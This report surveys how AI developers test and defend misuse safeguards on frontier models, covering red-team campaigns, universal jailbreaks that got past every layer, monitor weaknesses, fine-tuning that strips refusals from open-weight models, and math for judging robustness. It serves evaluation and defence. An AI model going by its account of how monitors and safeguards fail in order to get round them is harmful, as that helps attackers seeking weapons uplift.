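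The capability tests gave mixed results. SecureBio asked the agent ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who used a helpful-only version of the agent thought it could greatly speed up the work of graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

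### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI sorts biological content into three classes. "Weaponization" is help with almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" is practical help with making or modifying organisms, which could serve either a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. "Low-risk dual use" is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to keep its answers on dual-use work too general to act on.

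OpenAI's two-stage monitoring system checks every user message, tool call and final answer in real time. The first stage picks out biological content, then a reasoning model classifies it and decides whether the user may see it. OpenAI separately scans conversations for signs of an attacker. Human reviewers can ban accounts, and in extreme cases the company may notify the police.

OpenAI published results for each layer. On prompts that biologists had written while attacking the model, refusal training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set, which included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so it should do better against ordinary attacks. About 35% of what it flagged was content it should have allowed. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of hard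 attacks would get past both. The true share is probably higher, because a disguised request that gets past one language model may well get past another.

One weakness is that users can watch the agent's progress, so they might briefly see forbidden information before the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI judged that these glimpses would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm.

### What the testers found

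Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk limits. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many it resolved each way. The breakdown matters because a developer can remove a bad result by reclassifying the content as allowed, without fixing anything.

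FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking the agent's safeguards and found three ways past some of the layers but none past all of them. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat all of them.

Over four rounds of testing on o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, the AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would send the updated system back for further testing. The system card includes no results from that testing, so at launch the public had only OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

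The institute's testers had large advantages over real attackers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that they could read the monitor's private reasoning and work with account bans switched off. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August, some about configuration errors that let harmful content in or out unmoderated. According to OpenAI, the institute thought that by the end, developing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Such attacks were still possible, but OpenAI expected to ban anyone trying to build one.

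OpenAI had some evidence for that expectation. It ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active tester, and staff then banned their accounts. This test covers people who search for a jailbreak, but someone who receives a finished one triggers far fewer warnings. OpenAI relies on its bug bounty, social media monitoring and detection of the jailbreak in its own traffic to guard against that second case.

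OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped novices. Participants without a background in biosafety took two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents, one with ordinary internet tools and one with ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect and found none, but the published margins of error are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the first topic. OpenAI cites this trial as its reason to think that users can't assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking questions. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence for that, because in OpenAI's own threat model, an attacker persists for weeks or months.

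### GPT-5 goes out with a known jailbreak

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with the same monitors. OpenAI says in the system card that the model was still on the cusp of High, and that the company applied the rating mainly to prepare for stronger versions.

GPT-5 was the first model classified as High in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface developers use to build products on its models. OpenAI often can't tell whether a dangerous API request comes from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. It therefore introduced a field in which developers can identify their users, so that it can block one person without cutting off the developer. Developers whose traffic repeatedly includes dangerous requests may lose access if they refuse to use the field.

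Several groups attacked the new model:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 red-teamers with biology doctorates, through the API | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks reported, 3 with practically useful information |
| Participants on the public platform of Gray Swan, a security company | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98% |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | One possible attack past the monitoring, with badly degraded answers |
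| AI Security Institute | Not published | Several jailbreaks of the model itself, one of which got past every layer |

OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked the three useful reports in the first row. It also reviewed 60 examples from Gray Swan and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. These replays show that the monitor catches attacks designed mainly to beat the model. They are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the monitor, as the institute's testers did.

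OpenAI was still patching the institute's jailbreak when it published the system card. Its first claim for the safeguards was that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model, which is hard to reconcile with a known way past every layer. The argument for release therefore depended on enforcement. OpenAI wrote that anyone developing this jailbreak would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. Its framework permits that argument. The argument is reasonable while only government testers have the jailbreak, but it would become much weaker if the method leaked before the patch was ready.

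OpenAI applied the High safeguards to the versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering. In 2026 it also treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for one of its quick-answering models. It described its approach to safeguards as similar to that for earlier models in the series.

### Google DeepMind's undisclosed results

Google was slow to publish model documentation before any of its models came near the CBRN threshold. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". Google later reported that the model had reached none of its Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI had also published its system card for an earlier product, Deep Research, weeks after launch.

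Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on August 1, 2025, was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN, an early warning that a model may be close to the critical level. At that level, a model could significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that fifteen experts, seven of them from outside the company, estimated how much the model would help such an attacker. They found that it gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages. Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

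Google DeepMind's safeguards broadly resemble OpenAI's. It lists measures that stop the model from giving dangerous answers, limits on how much a person can use it, and offline monitoring in which human experts review what an automated system flags. The company can also disable abusive accounts. Red teams test the safeguards against universal jailbreaks and those that work on a single question. Google DeepMind used this evidence to write an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch.

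The card contains no results from those red teams, such as how many jailbreaks they found, how long that took, what share of attacks succeeded, or how often the safeguards blocked legitimate biologists. Google DeepMind discloses much more about the model's dangerous abilities, including how many hacking exercises it solved at each level of difficulty. The company has a good reason to withhold its threat models, which could help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to a count of red-teaming hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such figures without revealing how any jailbreak worked.

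By November, Google DeepMind had decided that Deep Think had not reached the critical level after all. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark and about as well on virology. Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the threshold partly because Google DeepMind had changed the test. Under its September 2025 framework, the test is whether the model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is harder to establish than technical knowledge.

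The change may be an improvement. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro would mostly save attackers time by summarizing public information, and that its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial that gave novices access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it published no figures from the trial, and the new threshold relies more on the judgement of its own experts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Google DeepMind was right to judge a more capable model further from the limit.

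The reclassification also meant that the release of Gemini 3 Pro no longer depended on its safeguards. Google DeepMind kept them as a precaution, writing that its guardrails "may include" filters on users' questions and further training, without specifying which of these it used. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of thresholds, which require an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

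Google DeepMind has since made its reports easier to find through *Model cards*, a public list with a date for each model. The date may be that of the latest update, so the list doesn't always show whether a card was ready at launch.

### xAI and Meta

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly criticized the launch as irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to verify. During those weeks, nobody outside xAI could read what tests it had run or what safeguards it had installed.

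xAI documented its next model sooner. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, the day the model came out, describes three safeguards. xAI trained the model on examples of correct refusals, filtered users' inputs, and added a fixed instruction to every API request reminding the model of the safety policy. The reminder depends on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead, so it adds less protection than a separate guard would. An input filter is separate, but it can miss a request whose danger becomes clear only in the answer. Anthropic's classifier tests had already shown the benefit of checking both inputs and outputs.

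xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, published in April 2026, covers a wider range of dangers than the company's earlier reporting. It assesses malicious use and dangerous abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and published a model card the same day. Meta reported using expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it published no scores. It offered a safeguard classifier, Llama Guard, as a separate download. Because Meta published the model's weights, anyone running the model could leave the classifier out. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both Meta and xAI an overall D for safety, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

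### Models without removable safeguards

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer has to show that the model would not be dangerous without them.

OpenAI tried to show this for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. Its researchers describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and call it malicious fine-tuning. They acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power might:

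1. They trained the model to stop refusing.
2. They trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarding good answers and letting it browse the web.
3. They gave the result the same kinds of capability tests that OpenAI uses for its own closed models.
4. They compared its scores with those of o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with those of other open models.

The altered model scored below o3 overall and only slightly above existing open models in biology. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High even after this training, and released it.

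This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what the model could do after an attack that OpenAI could not prevent. Its main limitation is that OpenAI had to run it once, before release, while attackers can keep trying for years with methods that nobody had thought of in 2025. Being weaker than o3 also may not leave much margin below the High threshold, because OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, published less than three weeks earlier, had described the company's previous models as already on the cusp of High.

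If developers compare their models only with other open models, each can publish one slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully say that it added little, while the total danger keeps growing. OpenAI had used this reasoning about small steps to justify its caution with ChatGPT agent. It didn't need to rely on the comparison for gpt-oss because it had the stronger argument that the model was below High, but a later developer whose model is above that level might need to.

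### How long one developer's safeguards help

The value of safeguards on closed models depends on how soon open models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year in late 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index of general ability to estimate that open models had trailed by about three months on average. The gpt-oss experiment suggests that the gap in biology was somewhat longer at the time, because a strong open model given extra training in biology still fell short of o3, which was then almost four months old.

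If the gap is 3 to 12 months, then sometime between October 2025 and July 2026 open models would have matched the abilities that led OpenAI to rate ChatGPT agent High. After that, the agent's safeguards would have done little to keep those abilities from a determined attacker, but would still have inconvenienced biologists. A developer's safeguards would be most useful on its newest models, where they would delay general access to each new ability by a few months.

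That delay can still be useful, since it gives governments and laboratories time to prepare. The estimate may also be too pessimistic, because equal scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee equal usefulness to someone making a weapon. Running a large open model is also harder for a novice than using a website, and a company that hosts one can add its own safeguards. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, and OpenAI removed some for gpt-oss. Such filtering is harder to undo than refusal training, although a model that can search the web may recover some of the removed information.

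Google DeepMind has begun to allow for the gap in its release decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. As with OpenAI's clause on competitors, the drawback is that the least protected open model could lower the standard for closed ones that millions of people find much easier to use.

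### What an outsider can check

| Case | Published results of attacks on the safeguards | Outside testing of the safeguards | What remains private |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Hours, numbers of jailbreaks and success rates for several campaigns | AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and others | The full Safeguards Report and the details of the attacks |
| Google DeepMind, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro | None | Outside red teams for Gemini 3 Pro, unnamed | The safety case and all figures on robustness |
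| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Average responses to harmful requests | No named outside tester | How the filters would hold up against a persistent attacker |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No figures for chemical or biological misuse | No named outside tester | The scores on its weapons tests |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Not applicable, since users can remove the safeguards | Anyone can repeat the fine-tuning | The altered model and some test questions |

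Readers can use OpenAI's figures to dispute its conclusions, as with the novice trial and the unpatched jailbreak, but the figures still come from OpenAI, as does the summary of what the British government's testers thought. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, similarly argues that OpenAI's security standard for a High model is so vague that outsiders could never disprove a claim to have met it. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer's assessment that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

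Outsiders can attack a closed model, but they risk losing their accounts, and the developer may change the safeguards before anyone can repeat the result. The published weights of gpt-oss don't change, and any laboratory with enough computing power can retrain the model to test whether OpenAI was right about its worst-case abilities. If OpenAI was wrong, however, it can't recall the model.

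## How testers judge whether safeguards are good enough

An outsider who had every red-teaming figure from a launch would still need a way to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Sixteen serious breaches in 179 submissions might be alarming or acceptable, depending on what the safeguards were for, who was attacking, and how quickly the company could fix the flaws. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere began to work out how to make that judgment.

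### Five steps to a decision

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, with a template of questions for developers to answer. A developer starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests turning a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The developer should also say which attackers it wants to stop, since safeguards that work against a lone amateur may fail against a criminal group.

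Next, the developer lists its safeguards. Some stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. The developer then gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or assess it.

The fourth step is to plan how to repeat the assessment after release. The developer decides whether the safeguards are sufficient only after this step, because it has to argue that they meet the requirement now and will continue to meet it. Good results at launch aren't enough without a plan for dealing with new jailbreaks. The institute also wants developers to show their reasoning to outside reviewers and, where possible, publish a redacted version.

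A developer could follow all five steps and still have no way to say whether 50 hours of resistance is sufficient.

### From hours of attack to an estimate of harm

Three months later, Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the institute, worked through the steps for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They wrote a safety case, which argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", according to the British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A safety case for one model therefore doesn't automatically cover its successor.

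The imaginary company proceeds as follows:

1. It converts a risk level from its safety framework into a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. It will not deploy a model above that number.
2. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need.
3. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the company plots how many each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent.
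4. The company adds the time that account bans would cost. It leaves the testers' accounts open but tells them when it would have banned them, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.
5. Experts estimate a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work, both without the model and with an unguarded version of it.
6. The company works out how far the safeguards delay the novice, and calculates the remaining risk.

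The sixth step uses a simple equation. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r/Q* days with an unguarded model. Getting past the safeguards takes a further *E(r)* days. Clymer and colleagues assume that

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where *p* is the chance of success after a given time. In other words, the safeguards delay the attacker without changing what he eventually learns. The annual risk is then

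R = a · D · p̄

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from each success, and p̄ the chance of success averaged over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. The model's uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack and each gives up after 90 days. With an unguarded model, each person's chance of success rises by one percentage point every 30 days, reaching 3% by day 90, compared with 0.6% without the model. The red team finds that each day of progress requires two more days of evading safeguards, so 90 days of work yields 30 days of progress and a 1% chance of success.

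The unguarded model would therefore add 0.24 successful attacks a year, or about one every four years. The guarded model would add 0.04, or one every 25 years. If each attack does $10 billion of damage, the guarded model adds $400 million of expected damage a year. A company with a limit of $500 million would release it.

The red team supplied only one of those numbers, the two days of evasion. If 20 people a year attempt an attack instead of 10, the added damage is $800 million, and the company has to hold the model back even though neither the model nor its safeguards have changed.

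| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurements, which the developer then extrapolates |
| Time lost to account bans | A separate test, plus expert judgement about illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Success with an unguarded model, and requests per day | Expert estimates that draw on capability tests |
| Success without the model | Expert estimate |
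| Attempts per year, attackers' patience and damage per success | Expert estimates |
| Time allowed for repairs | One month, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary |

Clymer and colleagues tested the repair time by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish their projects. In their example, it took three months to pass the limit, so a company that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would stay below it. That margin depends on the example's settings. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes only days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

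They list six assumptions behind the uplift calculation and say that some are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but news of a working jailbreak might attract more attackers. Another is that attempts are independent, but people copy what has worked. They also want red-teamers to have no equity in the company, since a shareholder has less reason to look hard for problems that would delay a launch.

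Clymer and colleagues describe the result as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally still better than having no model. Its main advantage is that readers can see the guesses behind it. A critic can dispute the figure of ten attempts a year, but would find much less to dispute in a phrase like "highly unlikely" or in Anthropic's argument of May 2025, which gave no overall estimate of risk. But a company eager to launch can choose ten when twenty is just as plausible, and the result will look equally scientific.

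### What 3,000 hours without a jailbreak can prove

Suppose that testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, which is close to the low end of the estimated effort in Anthropic's first bug bounty. If discoveries arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is

e^(−λT)

The chance of finding no jailbreaks falls to 5% when λT, the discovery rate multiplied by the hours of testing, is about 3. For 3,000 hours of testing, that is a rate of one discovery per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, testers would find at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. If they find none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours.

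Testers may find no universal jailbreaks before a model's release, and outside attackers may still find several afterward because many more people are trying. At a rate of one discovery per 1,000 hours, 10,000 hours of outside effort would produce ten universal jailbreaks on average.

The true rate could be much lower, but at one discovery per 10,000 hours, outsiders would have a 63% chance of finding at least one jailbreak in 10,000 hours. To be 95% confident that the chance of this happening was no more than 5%, the company would need about 580,000 hours of testing without a discovery, or nearly 300 people working full-time for a year. Human testing therefore can't realistically show that a popular model won't be jailbroken.

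A given rate of jailbreak discovery is more tolerable when developers fix each jailbreak quickly. If outsiders find ten jailbreaks in a year and each works for five days, attackers have a working jailbreak for at most 50 days, or about one day in seven. If each is fixed within a day, the maximum falls to ten days. Neither figure counts jailbreaks that their finders keep secret.

The calculation also assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a discovery, which is false because attackers learn. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, nobody got through all the questions in less than 33 hours. If 300 people had each given up after ten hours, they would have logged 3,000 hours and found nothing, even if many would have succeeded by continuing. The formula gives the same result for ten people spending 300 hours each, which would be a much harder test.

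Skill matters at least as much. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models with attacks built mostly from publicly available ideas. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones, and counted a combination as universal if it passed FAR.AI's 75% mark in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations |
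|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance multiplied the success rate by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. A discovery rate measured with unskilled attackers is therefore a poor guide to how often skilled ones will succeed. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety.

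For the two models that nobody broke, Timm and colleagues reason as in the 3,000-hour calculation. They are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak with their method would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. They give the same figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it seems to reflect how much they tested more than how strong each safeguard is. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which a persistent attacker would probably use.

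Grading errors can hide a successful jailbreak. The automated grader missed 24% of the answers that human reviewers considered harmful, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. This casts some doubt on the findings of no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, although the grader did detect ten for the older Grok 4.3. The results for Claude and GPT look more reliable, because reviewers found no harmful answers in 200 responses from earlier versions of those models.

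Finally, test results for one version of a system may not hold for the next. Developers patch their classifiers during testing, so 3,000 hours of attacks may be spread across several versions, and a new model can be weaker than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on its most severe class of biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's training led it to respond safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI added new safeguards around the model that may more than make up for the difference, but testing GPT-5.5 can't show whether they do.

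### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Most of the figures below come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, and from the talk by Davies. The last row comes from a 2026 test described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Systems and domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
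|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes for the earlier, over 7 hours for the later |
| Recent systems from two providers, biology | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
| One system in two domains | About 5 hours for biology, about 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The improvement in the first row is about 40-fold, but it compares only two systems, so it doesn't establish a trend for the industry. Testers broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system. That is real progress, because a novice can copy a public attack but would need far longer than an expert to devise one.

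The differences between companies come mainly from how much they invest in defences. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Biology is the best-defended domain partly because companies built extra monitors for it. It may also be easier to defend, since fewer legitimate users need the answers that attackers want.

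Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team's attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved. If attackers and defenders improve equally fast, the time needed to break a company's safeguards could stay at six hours even as those safeguards become much stronger.

Expert times also show that hours from different tests are hard to compare. If the institute's experts find a jailbreak in seven hours, the system doesn't resist all attackers for thousands of hours, even if bounty hunters have spent that long failing to break it. The institute's testers often have better access as well as more skill, so their times are closer to a worst case than to what a typical attacker would need.

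In independent tests in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, including those with classifier guards. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, Timm and colleagues found that the best-defended models withstood all their attacks. This is consistent with the institute's findings, because none of those attacks adapted to the target.

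### Can anyone show that safeguards are robust?

Sceptics conclude from this record that no company can meet the release condition. Davies thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. In the institute's tests, the jailbreaks reliably extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which weakens the argument that a jailbroken model is too impaired to be dangerous.

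The sceptics' best recent example is GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarized OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

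OpenAI and other developers reply that the condition concerns how much effort an attack takes, whether the company notices it, and how quickly the company repairs the safeguards. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers throughout that chain. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also promised to reproduce and fix reported jailbreaks, then test the fixes.

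OpenAI overstates how much effort some attacks would take. It argues that a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true only if a single failure ruins the whole attempt. Suppose an attack takes 100 exchanges and each jailbreak works 90% of the time. An attacker who must start again after any failure will complete about one attempt in 38,000, while one who can retry the failed exchange needs about 111 exchanges in total. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that lasts through a long task, like those the institute found, mostly avoids the need for a new jailbreak at each exchange.

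Even the price of a jailbreak depends on how people calculate it. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24. In their technical report, Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply before confirming one, and $954 for an attacker who tests every candidate in full. The ranking of the models stays the same, but a company that promised to make jailbreaks cost at least $500 could pass or fail depending on the method used.

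Outside testers have difficulty verifying that a company has fixed its safeguards. The jailbreak that the institute developed for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that this included long exchanges where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. An unverified fix leaves a large gap in any case for release that depends on it.

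The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a system to be unbreakable, and the 3,000-hour calculation suggests that nobody will by testing alone. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks don't require proof that a system is unbreakable. The developers' reading is better, but it also lets them release their models, so they should have to support it with evidence about how much effort a jailbreak takes, how well they detect jailbreaks and how well they fix the weaknesses.

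A useful experiment would have the same experts attack a system again after each round of repairs, with the same access and time. If breaking the system took six hours at first, then 30, then 100, the repairs would be fixing underlying weaknesses, whereas a few hours every round would mean the company was only blocking individual attacks. The GPT-5.6 results for cybersecurity look more like the second case, although testers who learn from each round would also make progress look slower than it is.

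Researchers also need larger trials in which novices use a working jailbreak. Anthropic's small trial found no significant benefit from one jailbreak, while the institute's experts got answers nearly as good as those from a model without safeguards. Both findings may be correct, because jailbreaks vary and a novice may not be able to use an accurate answer. How much a jailbreak helps novices could well differ between biology and cybersecurity.

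Detection is the easiest part to test, although outsiders find it the hardest to observe. A developer could let the institute attack its live service through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who review suspicious traffic. Some testers would search for their own jailbreak, and others would start with one that already works. The developer could then publish how many accounts obtained 30 dangerous answers before it banned them, and how many days it took to fix each jailbreak.

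## 2026: developers rewrite the condition

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard before releasing a model past the CBRN threshold. Version 3.0 drops this requirement. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections, but it promises to hold a model back only in a few situations that depend on its competitors.

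### What became of the ASL-3 requirement

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include classifier guards at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for exempt users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. The new version drops the deployment standard's seven criteria and the duty, as a last resort, to withdraw a model that doesn't meet them. The nearest equivalent is an industry-wide recommendation that developers make a strong argument that their products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should include a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably defeat the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It also narrowed the threshold to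 chemical and biological weapons, leaving out radiological and nuclear ones.

The change matters most when a more capable model arrives. Version 2.2 required safeguards good enough for the model being released, whereas Anthropic now promises safeguards comparable to an earlier system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled attacker needs 50 hours to get past the classifiers, and that a 2025 model would then raise a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 2%. If a 2027 model would raise it to 10%, Anthropic would still keep its promise with the same 50 hours of resistance, even though the public would be in much more danger.

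It is also unclear which system Anthropic means by its "initial" classifiers. It is most likely the one that launched with Claude Opus 4, because the policy links to the May 2025 announcement. The prototype from Anthropic's first bug bounty blocked too many legitimate requests, and Anthropic never sold it.

A footnote makes Anthropic's promise of "equally or more robust measures over time" less certain. It describes the company's list of plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy changes, and to make a strong attempt not to increase the risk significantly. Under those commitments, it could weaken a classifier and disclose the change afterwards, though the promise suggests it could not. If the two conflict, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling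 Officer decides what the policy means.

| Danger | Version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice could make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | Keep protections at least as robust as the existing ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams get no significant help |
| Experts could make a far more destructive weapon | ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had yet to define | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use | Even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
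| AI could do the work of large research teams | Stronger security and a case that the model's own goals pose an acceptable risk | Public goals, outside review and regular reports | Even attackers backed by leading states get no significant help |

The second row shows the largest retreat. In version 2.2, Anthropic called for stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous and promised to describe them before training or deploying any model that needed them. In version 3.0, it promises broader coverage at the same strength, and only recommends greater resistance to jailbreaks for all developers.

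The public goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic grades its own progress and may change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower one merely because it can't reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build the automated jailbreak finder, and the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. That goal measures how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, and the company could meet it before fixing the jailbreaks it found, so the goal can't replace a rule about when a model is safe to release.

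### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic now explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and internal models that pose significant additional risks. For each threat, the company describes the models' abilities, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that remains. It also reports whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

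These reports are broader than the Safeguards Report of May 2025, which covered one model and one kind of danger. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. But the reports are less closely tied to releases. Under version 2.2, executives had to approve a Safeguards Report before Anthropic deployed a model that needed ASL-3 protections. Risk Reports follow a calendar instead, and when Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between them, it publishes a discussion of how that model changes the previous analysis.

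Executives now also have to answer a different question. Version 2.2 was meant to keep risks at an acceptable level, while in a Risk Report Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks. An executive who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a much larger risk under the new test than under the old one.

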